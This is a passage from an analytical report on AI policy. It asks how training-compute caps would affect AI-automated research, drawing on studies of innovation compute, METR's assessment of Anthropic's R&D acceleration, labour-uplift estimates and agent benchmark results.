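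Industry practitioners report that many ideas succeed in small experiments and then disappoint at larger sizes, which offers some support for the sceptics. Scher (2026) cites these reports in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* and concludes that nobody has publicly established how far compute limits frontier research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, also call the evidence mixed. They think the limited data suggest that software alone cannot drive an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, but they do not know whether experiments need this.

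### How much compute past innovations needed

One way to find out is to look at how much compute useful discoveries have required. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 36 innovations used in the pre-training, or first general round of training, of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including the comparison models, and estimated the speed of the hardware.

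The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight GPUs. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most of these nine were faster ways to do the same mathematics, so nobody had to train a whole model to check them. Some still needed many chips. ZeRO, which spreads training across many GPUs, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under strict compute limits. A limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half, as would a limit of eight H100s. Scher puts the GPT-2 limit at around 10²¹ FLOP, a thousandth of the lowest training cap among the proposals compared earlier. Barnett's limits are also stricter because they cover all of the experiments behind an innovation, while a training cap applies to each model separately.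 A training cap would therefore have prevented very little of this initial research.

New discoveries are taking more compute, however. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year and the hardware capacity about 2.1-fold. If these trends continue, the typical innovation of this kind in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, and the typical hardware will equal about 1,000 H100s. With chips at 40% of full speed, a developer with 100,000 H100s could do 10²⁴ FLOP of experiments in about seven hours, while one with 1,000 would need about a month. Rising compute requirements would therefore put small followers at a disadvantage long before they hindered the leaders.

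These trends also bear on the question Chan and colleagues leave open. Experiments grew 2.5-fold a year in Barnett's sample, while the largest training runs grew about fivefold. This suggests experiments must grow with frontier models, but less than proportionally. The evidence is weak because published papers may not reflect what leading companies do in private.

### What a count of innovations leaves out

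Barnett counts every innovation equally and leaves measuring their value to future work. This is the study's most important limitation, because an innovation's value depends little on the compute used to develop it. RMSNorm, a simpler way to keep the numbers inside a network within a steady range, took more than three times as much compute to develop as the transformer. It improves efficiency only modestly, whereas the switch to transformers accounts for most of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

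A strict limit would not necessarily have ruled out the most valuable innovations. The transformer, a highly valuable one, falls well below a limit set at GPT-2's training compute. Weighting innovations by value could therefore make such limits look even less effective, though one example is weak evidence.

The count also leaves out failed experiments, the earlier work each paper built on, and later tests showing that the idea still worked in large models. The total compute used to find and confirm an innovation could be many times the figure for its first paper. But researchers with little compute would probably run smaller tests and abandon failures sooner. Barnett therefore treats his figures as a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but not on the compute they needed.

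His sample also excludes post-training and the unpublished methods of closed companies, which may matter more for today's leaders than anything in Llama 3. The study is good evidence that valuable ideas can start on modest hardware, but much weaker evidence that researchers with only that hardware could tell which of their ideas were valuable.

### Improvements that depend on scale

Some improvements multiply effective compute by about the same factor in small and large training runs. Others help little in small runs but more as runs grow. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call the first kind compute-independent and the second compute-dependent. They estimated from published results that the transformer multiplied effective compute by 20 to 50, and that mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, multiplied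 it by 7 to 11. They classed both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent changes they examined each multiplied effective compute by less than 2.

They then tested several changes on small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million weights. For each change, they measured how much sooner the modified model reached the unmodified model's final accuracy, expressed as a multiplier. A multiplier below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

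| Change | Their classification | Multiplier, smaller model | Multiplier, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (steadies the network's internal numbers) | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode word order) | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention (faster use of GPU memory) | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model runs) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
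| Sparse attention (considers fewer of the earlier words) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues read these results as support for their classification, but the support is weak. The two compute-dependent changes improved with size, as expected, but neither became useful. Multi-query attention was a poor test because its main benefit is making finished models run faster. The combined multiplier from the supposedly compute-independent changes fell by about half in the larger model. If that decline continued, those changes would be worth little at the size of a frontier model. However, two small model sizes cannot establish a trend, and the researchers stopped each run far short of full training.

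The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cover a wider range of model sizes and give clearer results. Gundlach and colleagues removed several of the improvements made to transformers since 2017 and compared the older design with the modern one. The modern design's advantage stayed about the same as the models grew, so those improvements seem to work at every scale. But the improvements were small, and their effects overlapped. In small models, all the changes from the LSTM to the modern transformer together gave a multiplier of 7.9, while multiplying their separate effects predicts 21.7. A leader that finds ten small improvements should therefore expect a smaller combined gain than it would get by multiplying their separate effects.

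The large gains came from the two scale-dependent changes, the transformer and the better balance between model size and training data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the study of 231 models by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, had found that changes in how performance scales with model size and data contributed very little. It relied on historical models, which grew larger in the same years that methods improved, so the effects of size and method are hard to separate. Gundlach's experiments separate them directly, so they are more convincing on this point, although they depend on a long extrapolation from small runs.

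The two changes also show why it is hard to say whether small experiments are enough. Sanderson and colleagues calculate that the first transformer matched the best rival translation model with less than a twentieth of the training compute. Its advantage was already clear, though nobody could yet see how much better it would become. Small experiments were less reliable for choosing the balance between model size and data. In 2020, an influential study based largely on small models recommended too little training data. The mistake made almost no difference at the sizes in that study, but it wasted a lot of compute in larger runs. By 2023, correcting it was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 3.7.

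### What a cap does to each kind

A cap would hardly affect the search for scale-independent improvements, because developers could find them in small experiments and then use them in runs at the cap. The search also suits automated research, since many agents could work on it at once. But followers could make the same discoveries with few chips, so the leader's advantage from these improvements would be less secure.

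Existing improvements that help more at larger scales would stop gaining value under a cap, but developers could still find new ones that help at or below it. Developers who obeyed the cap could neither confirm nor benefit from an improvement that helped only in larger runs. Such an improvement could affect the lead only if officials later raised the cap or somebody broke it.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a simple formula, in which T is training compute and A is the quality of methods:

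capability = min(A, T) × T

If T is 100, better methods raise capability until A also reaches 100, and then have no effect until T rises. If real improvements worked this way, a cap would eventually stop progress even with unlimited research labour, and a follower would catch up once its own methods reached the same limit.

The same paper also gives a reason to doubt that things would go that far. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. Under a lasting cap, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that make better use of a fixed amount of compute, as university researchers already do. Nobody knows how many such methods remain to be found.

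A common cap would also remove one of the leaders' existing advantages. When a new method works best at scale, a developer with larger training runs gains more from it, even if the method is published. If everyone trains with 10²⁵ FLOP, the same method is about equally useful to all developers, so the leader gains an advantage only from methods that others do not yet have.

### Experiments with a fixed target

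At present, researchers are always trying to predict how a method will work in a model larger than any they have trained. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a test that takes 1% of the compute of a frontier run today will take 0.04% of one in two years. A cap would keep the figure at 1%. Developers could also check whether their small tests had correctly predicted the results of full-size runs, and use what they learned in the next round. These checks would become less reliable whenever a new design changed the relationship between small and large runs, but the size of the final model would no longer add uncertainty.

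The supply of near-frontier experiments would change even more. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If training runs grow fivefold a year, the number of near-frontier experiments those chips can run falls by about a third each year, but it would rise 3.3-fold a year if training runs stayed the same size and the stock of chips kept growing. So even if experiments and labour are strong complements, as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests, a training cap would loosen the compute constraint on any developer that kept buying chips. The constraint would remain if the agreement also froze the supply of chips or limited research compute directly.

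Whether limited compute stops the feedback depends heavily on the level of the cap. The table below shows how many full-size test runs a developer could complete in a year if it used all of its chips for them and the chips ran at 40% of full speed.

| Training cap (FLOP) | With 100,000 H100s | With 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | About 1,260 | About 126 |
| 10²⁵ | About 126 | About 13 |
| 10²⁷ | About 1.3 | One every eight years |

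Under the lowest cap, even the smaller developer could test more than a hundred ideas a year at full size. The larger one could test ten times as many, but many of the extra tests would probably go to less promising ideas. Under the highest cap, both would have to extrapolate from smaller tests. The larger developer could run about 126 tests a year at a hundredth of the cap, and the smaller one about 13. A shortage of experiments is therefore more likely under a high cap than a low one to slow the feedback and to leave the advantage with whoever has the most chips.

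## How much faster AI research has become inside leading companies

The strength of the feedback depends on how much AI adds to research, and companies keep most of the relevant data private. The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason.

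If that is right, automated research is already speeding up progress at one leading company, Anthropic. But its spending on compute was also growing quickly, so the result does not directly show what would happen under a cap on training compute.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

A METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's news summary *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment for this work, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that donations fund METR.

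The benchmark scores included models that Anthropic had not released. Employees can use such models in their research long before their public release, so release dates alone are a misleading measure of progress. METR did not test the unreleased models itself. It worked from records and interviews, and Anthropic could decline individual requests, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

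Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This kind of secrecy directly affects how quickly followers can copy the leaders.

The redactions cover some of the most important steps in METR's argument. They remove its reasons for believing that AI causes most of the current speedup, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), and its analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Readers can check part of the evidence for a speedup,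 but they largely have to trust METR's explanation of what caused it.

### How firm the estimate is

The public part of the case relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that, in METR's main analysis, Anthropic's progress on AECI has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

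The true uncertainty is wider than that interval. Brinsa points out that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. The index also requires an assumption about how difficulty is distributed across tasks. If the hardest tasks are much harder than the rest, a model that solves them has made more progress. Other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4.

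The benchmark data alone therefore cannot rule out a small speedup. METR's overall judgment of about 2 also draws on the redacted evidence, and METR said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with this judgment.

It also matters whether Anthropic's models made a single jump or began to improve at a lasting faster rate, because a jump adds to a developer's lead only once, while a faster rate can keep adding to it. On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a combination of the two fits quite well. In that version, scores jumped with the arrival of Mythos, a larger type of Claude model, and then rose about 1.6 times as fast as before. METR thought a lasting change was more plausible than a jump alone, given the newest unreleased models. The trend became steeper in both analyses, but by different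 amounts.

All these figures are for tasks with clear instructions and results that are easy to check. Progress may be slower on open-ended work such as deciding which experiments are worth running.

### How much of the speedup METR credits to AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

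The published interviews suggest how AI might have this effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and a third favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, so the 80% figure is best read as METR's informed guess.

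METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is relevant to the dispute over experiment compute, but it applies to a company that can keep buying chips.

### From a doubled pace to labour uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have multiplied researchers' useful work by much more than 2, because progress also depends on compute. Cotra estimates this labour uplift in three steps. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

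**Faster compute multipliers.** If training compute grew no faster than before, better methods must account for all of the extra progress. The required increase in their pace is

speedup in compute multipliers = S + (S − 1) × c/m

Here S is the overall speedup, and c and m are the doublings per year that training compute and better methods used to contribute. If they contributed equally, doubling the overall pace requires compute multipliers to arrive 3 times as fast. If methods contributed twice as much as training compute, compute multipliers must arrive 2.5 times as fast.

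Cotra's own estimate is about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because she is uncertain about both the size of the speedup and AI's share of it. The calculation assumes that each extra point on the capability index represents the same proportional increase in effective compute.

Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally in the search for better methods, and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 1. Under these assumptions, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so making discovery 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

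The result is sensitive to the weight on labour. With the weight of 0.55 from the research growth model described earlier, the range becomes 3.5 to 7.4. With a weight of one-third, based on the Epoch AI essay that gave compute two-thirds, it becomes 8 to 27. If the elasticity were well below 1, even unlimited labour might not be enough.

This step also assumes that experiment compute stayed on its earlier growth path. If it grew faster, less of the speedup came from labour.

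Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so new ideas get harder to find. The human staff still grows at roughly the old rate, so AI has to supply more and more labour to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to perhaps 10, with wide uncertainty.

The research growth model gives a similar figure under some assumptions. Suppose efficiency used to grow ninefold a year and β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find, is 0.4. For compute multipliers to arrive 2.5 times as fast, the labour uplift would at first have to be about 5.3. The required uplift would rise to 9.6 after three months at the new pace and about 17 after six months. The estimate of 10 therefore depends heavily on how long the faster pace has lasted.

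It depends even more on which overall speedup figure is right. The table applies the first two steps to four of METR's benchmark estimates. The calculation assumes that better methods accounted for between half and two-thirds of earlier progress, that labour and experiment compute have equal weight, and that AI labour caused the whole speedup.

| Overall speedup | Speedup in compute multipliers | Labour uplift needed at first |
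|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.15 to 1.2 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 2.4 to 2.8 | 5.5 to 7.8 |
| 2.9 | 3.9 to 4.8 | 15 to 23 |

Cotra describes a labour uplift of 10 as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passed outside. This differs from having ten times as many researchers, because large teams duplicate work and spend time coordinating. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved as much by hiring any number of people.

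### Anthropic's own estimates

Cotra notes that her figure is close to what Anthropic's employees report. In informal polls on the company's internal messaging system in October, they said the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the staff survey results provided little evidence about overall risk. It cited the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

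Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responds to a later figure, a fourfold productivity uplift from the Mythos model. Taken literally, this means that Anthropic would be equally well off if its employees had no AI but worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research thought an uplift that large very unlikely. People may instead have reported how much AI sped up the tasks they gave it, leaving out the work it did not help with.

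Anthropic has also reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. If coding is half of a researcher's work and AI leaves the other half unchanged, the square-root rule gives an uplift of about 2.8. The true uplift would be lower if AI writes longer code for the same purpose or code of little value, and higher if AI also helps with the rest of the work.

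Controlled experiments could eventually replace these rough measures. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models and asked them to make a training script run faster. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This is a 1.8-fold speedup from a change of model, but it comes from a pilot on a single task. The comparison did not include people working without AI, so it does not measure the total uplift from AI.

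Anthropic's estimates of the overall pace are closer to METR's. In a public report in August 2026, the company said AI had produced a significant speedup, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

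Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2, so it matters whether the speedup is just below or just above that figure. The company reaches the threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automation plausibly explains the change. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic later told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already has.

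The published estimates rose during the autumn. Mowshowitz lists a speedup of at least 1.5 from the Claude Opus 5.5 documentation, about 1.7 from a Haiku model's documentation, and then 1.9 from METR. The last increase came from adding newer internal models to the capability index. The added data is useful, but 1.7 and 1.9 come from the same index, so they do not independently confirm each other.

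### The part played by research compute

METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause of the speedup, but research compute, which includes compute for experiments, could still have grown faster. On these grounds, Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI accounts for less than half of the speedup.

Tadepalli argues that if AI helps researchers produce ideas and code faster, each extra chip for experiments becomes more useful, which gives the company a strong reason to supply more of them. The argument uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt with the same weights as the research growth model, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute. Suppose AI multiplies useful labour by K and the company responds by multiplying its research compute by K. The pace of research then rises by a factor of K, with 55% of the increase, on a logarithmic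 scale, due to labour and 45% due to compute.

Splitting METR's 80% in those proportions gives AI 44% and research compute 36%. The remaining 20% belongs to hiring and other factors.

If research compute grew this way, Cotra's estimate of labour uplift is also too high. The next table shows what would be needed for compute multipliers to arrive 2.5 times as fast under Greenblatt's weights. It leaves out hiring and the rising difficulty of finding new ideas to keep the comparison simple.

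| Response of research compute | Extra research compute, relative to the old trend | Labour uplift needed | Labour's share of the speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed on its old trend | None | 5.3 | 100% |
| Rose partly, because extra compute became costly | 1.5 times | 3.8 | About 80% |
| Rose in step with useful labour | 2.5 times | 2.5 | 55% |

The middle row shows one way METR's figure could still be right. Tadepalli's basic calculation assumes that each additional unit of compute costs the same, but a company may have to pay more for scarce chips or take them away from paying customers. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost of an additional unit rises about 2.5 times with every doubling of compute. If labour and compute are complements, according to the same summary, AI's share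 stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold.

METR's figure could also be right if Anthropic was slow to move compute to research. But the company would then have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, which Tadepalli finds hard to believe of a business that watches its compute so closely. A third possibility is that labour matters far more than compute, with weights nearer 0.9 and 0.1. But companies spend more on research compute than on staff, which suggests that labour's weight is, if anything, below 0.55.

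METR may also have been answering a different question. If Anthropic bought extra research compute only because AI had made it more useful, then in one sense AI also caused that part of the speedup, and both accounts could be correct. A policymaker who wants to know the effect of restricting research compute still needs separate estimates of what AI and the extra compute contributed.

The weak point in Tadepalli's case is the lack of direct evidence that research compute grew faster than before. Anthropic's total spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But that total includes the cost of serving customers, and rapid growth throughout the period could explain a change of pace in late 2025 only if it rose above the earlier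 trend.

Anthropic had the means to expand. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI. One employee told METR that ideas and compute now limited researchers and code no longer did, which would give the company a reason to buy more chips.

Other analysts assume that no such shift took place. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, assumes that compute kept growing at the same rate while labour accelerated. He concludes that AI has already produced a roughly twofold speedup without running short of experiments, and that this rules out the strongest versions of the bottleneck objection. If Tadepalli is right, experiments increased along with labour, so the episode provides much weaker evidence about whether labour can replace experiments.

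Figures on how Anthropic divided its research compute before and after October 2025 could settle much of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular public reporting on how developers allocate compute and how much research AI performs. The company also plans to give outside evaluators continuing access to its internal data.

### What would remain under a training cap

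The speedup happened while Anthropic's training compute was still growing, and a cap would stop that growth. On Cotra's assumptions, growth in training compute accounted for between a third and a half of the earlier progress. If the overall pace has doubled and methods keep improving at their new rate, a cap would leave progress at about 1.5 to 1.7 times the old pace. If the overall pace has instead risen 1.4 times, a cap would leave progress at 0.9 to 1.1 times the old pace, roughly canceling the effect of automation.

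Better methods might not keep arriving at that rate under a cap. Some methods become valuable only as training runs grow, and METR's data come from a company whose runs were growing. Davidson says the assessment does not address how far progress depends on such methods, though he takes METR's failure to find bottlenecks as some evidence against a large slowdown. The calculation is therefore more likely to overstate progress under a cap than to understate it.

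The speedup would also depend on the rules for research compute. Suppose Tadepalli is right that this compute rose in step with useful labour, and that compute multipliers now arrive 2.5 times as fast. Returning research compute to its old trend would reduce that speedup to about 1.7 times. Freezing it completely would reduce the speedup further each year, because research compute was already growing rapidly under the old trend. A cap only on individual training runs would have neither effect.

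Davidson similarly distinguishes between AI soon automating research and AI progress continuing to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. He regards METR's findings as strong evidence for the first and moderate evidence for the second. Recent models have added more research labour than he expected, but a shortage of compute could still slow progress later. This reading seems right, because the assessment makes a real speedup at a leading company likely but does not test whether progress would keep accelerating with compute held constant.

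### Whether Anthropic is pulling away

METR gives two possible reasons, other than Anthropic pulling ahead of its rivals, why the figure is 1.9 for Anthropic's own models but 1.4 when all developers' models are included. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case the scores would not compare the companies fairly.

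Neither reading establishes that Anthropic's methods are improving faster than its rivals' methods. Anthropic also went through a relatively slow period before late 2025, as Brinsa notes, so part of the later increase could be a recovery. And a company that doubles its pace gains on its rivals only if they have sped up by less. Comparing their rates of improvement would require similar access to several companies over the same months, including to their unreleased models' scores.

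## What AI agents can and cannot do in efficiency research

The search for better training methods involves several kinds of work, and AI agents are much better at some than at others. One is choosing a research direction or inventing a new method. Another is engineering, which means writing code, running experiments and fixing whatever breaks. A third is tuning, which means repeatedly adjusting a method to improve a clear score. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled does not distinguish between these kinds of work.

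The work that agents do badly limits how much they can speed up research overall. If agents do half of a team's work a hundred times as fast as people but can't help with the other half, the team finishes only about twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. If agents do nine-tenths of the work at that speed, the team finishes about nine times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) give it as a reason why rapid gains in some kinds of research may not add up to rapid progress overall.

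### Why efficiency suits automated search

An agent can tune a training method for days without supervision if a computer can score every attempt. Efficiency research has two good scores: the loss a model reaches with a fixed amount of training compute, and the time or computation needed to reach a fixed loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that was not in its training data. A lower result on either score means a more efficient method.

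Autoresearch, a 2026 project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, uses such a score. An agent works in a short loop on the training code for a small transformer, and an automatic test scores each of its many trials on loss or efficiency (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind system, had already applied the idea more widely. A language model proposed changes to programs, automatic tests scored the results, and the search built on the better ones. Kapoor and Narayanan note that companies already use agents productively to make AI systems faster and more efficient, and they expect quick progress wherever success is this easy to check.

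However, measuring training time is different from measuring computation, and the difference matters under a training cap. Suppose an agent rewrites a kernel, the low-level code that carries out an operation on a chip, so that training takes 20% less time but performs the same arithmetic. The final run still uses the same number of FLOP, so a developer at the cap gets no better model. The developer can run more experiments on the same chips, and perhaps more agents too, which raises E and I in the research growth model. A change that reaches the same loss with 20% fewer operations raises A, the algorithmic efficiency.

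### Why a gain on a small model may disappear

Agents usually test ideas on small models, where each trial takes little compute. The gains may not carry over to large models, because a change may correct a weakness that large models don't have, or the best setting may shift as models grow. In Sanderson and colleagues' tests, for example, the combined gain was much smaller in the larger of the two models.

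Automated search also produces flukes. Two training runs of the same model end with slightly different losses because they start from different random numbers. If an agent tries 1,000 changes that do nothing, the luckiest will appear to beat the original by about three times the usual random variation. Repeating the winning run several times exposes most flukes, but a developer has enough compute for only a few repeats of runs near the cap.

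A better check is to train at several sizes. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a research update from the AI company Magic, compares Magic's pre-training method with those behind leading open models. Magic trained at four compute budgets, from about 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP, and fitted a curve to the results. It calculated a multiplier over Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra of 47 on private code, 35 on research papers and 15 on mathematical reasoning. So a gain that holds across a thousandfold range of training compute can still vary threefold with the choice of test.

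Choosing the score is therefore a research decision. *SWE-PreTrain* (Chai, 2026) questions whether scores based on general text pick the best methods for coding agents. Chai instead scored small models on how well they predicted the commands and edits in 495 recorded coding sessions, and used that score to guide the research before testing any model on real software tasks. The largest resulting model, with 905 million weights, solved 34 of 91 tasks. An automated search would have improved general text prediction just as readily if given that score, so choosing what to measure required judgement.

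Public tests of AI agents rarely involve large models. OpenRSI, an open research community, plans a pre-training test on models with 550 million to about 2.5 billion parameters, using 18,432 H100-hours per run. If the GPUs operate at 40% of their peak speed, each run would use about 3 × 10²² FLOP, or roughly 1/400 of a 10²⁵ FLOP cap.

### Efficiency gains that agents have found

Anthropic gives its models a program that trains a small language model on a CPU and asks them to make the program run as fast as possible. Clark's *Automating AI Research* lists the average speedups over the original code: 2.9 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 16.5 for Opus 4.5 in November, 30 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 52 for Claude Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic expects a human researcher to need four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speedup.

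That is a very large improvement in eleven months, but a 52-fold speedup does not amount to a 52-fold compute multiplier. The speedup depends on how slow the original program was, and frontier developers have already spent years optimising their real training code. Much of the gain probably comes from using the processor better, which saves time without reducing the number of operations counted under a cap. The human figure also covers only a day's work.

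The NanoGPT speedrun is a harder test because skilled people have competed at it for a long time. Contestants train a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights to a loss of 3.28 on eight H100s (Blanco, 2026). Blanco's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a results page from the AI company Prime Intellect, covers 153 runs in which 18 models worked on their own to improve the optimizer, the rule for how each training step changes the weights. It reports how much of the gap between the starting method and the human record each model closed.

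| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by its best result | Agent time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 |

Kirgis and colleagues list the speedrun among the tasks where agents have beaten human experts, but no agent on this chart had reached the human record. The gains are also modest in absolute terms. The scores imply that the starting method needed about 3,290 units, Fable 5's best method 2,726 and the human record 2,600. If a unit is one training step, as the size of the numbers suggests, and every step uses the same amount of compute, Fable 5 found a compute multiplier of about 1.2. About half of its improvement came on the first day, and the rest took more than a week.

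Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did nearly as well as Claude Opus 5. Small differences in the table mean little because the tools and running times varied, but models from outside the leading American companies can clearly do this kind of tuning.

Agents have done less well at post-training. In PostTrainBench, they try to raise the test scores of small open models. Clark reports that the best agents scored between 25% and 28% as of April 2026, compared with 51% for the versions the models' own developers post-trained.

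### Engineering at OpenAI and Mirendil

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes what agents do for the company's own researchers, rather than how they perform on tasks designed for benchmarks. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

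These figures measure how long agents ran and what that cost, not how much they achieved. An agent can spend eight hours on a useless experiment, so 3.1 agent-workdays may be worth much more or much less than 3.1 days of a researcher's time. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI points out that its available compute had also grown a lot.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January. Every category had grown by August, especially technical help and monitoring of runs, but high-level planning remained a very small share. Output is an imperfect measure of the agents' role in planning, because an important decision may take one sentence and its implementation thousands of lines.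 But OpenAI also states that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

Agents often needed help with the engineering too. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's figures from November measure success without any help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates:

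| Task | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models. That code helps determine how many agents a developer can run on its chips, so the weakness directly affects the feedback loop.

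The time an agent saves depends on how long people spend explaining tasks and checking results. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, explaining and checking take half an hour, and the person starts again from scratch if the agent fails. With a 23% success rate, delegating the task takes 2.8 hours of human time on average, which saves almost no time. At 46% the average falls to 2.1 hours, and at 79% to 1.1. The doubling in success since March could therefore have had a large practical effect, although delegation would have been worthwhile earlier if people could use parts of the failed attempts.

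OpenAI's figures are somewhat uncertain because an AI system judged whether each task in the September analysis had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was unclear. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, so the success rates may not apply to the work they keep for themselves. OpenAI still describes people as "central to AI development" (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*), even though some of its researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents' work a day.

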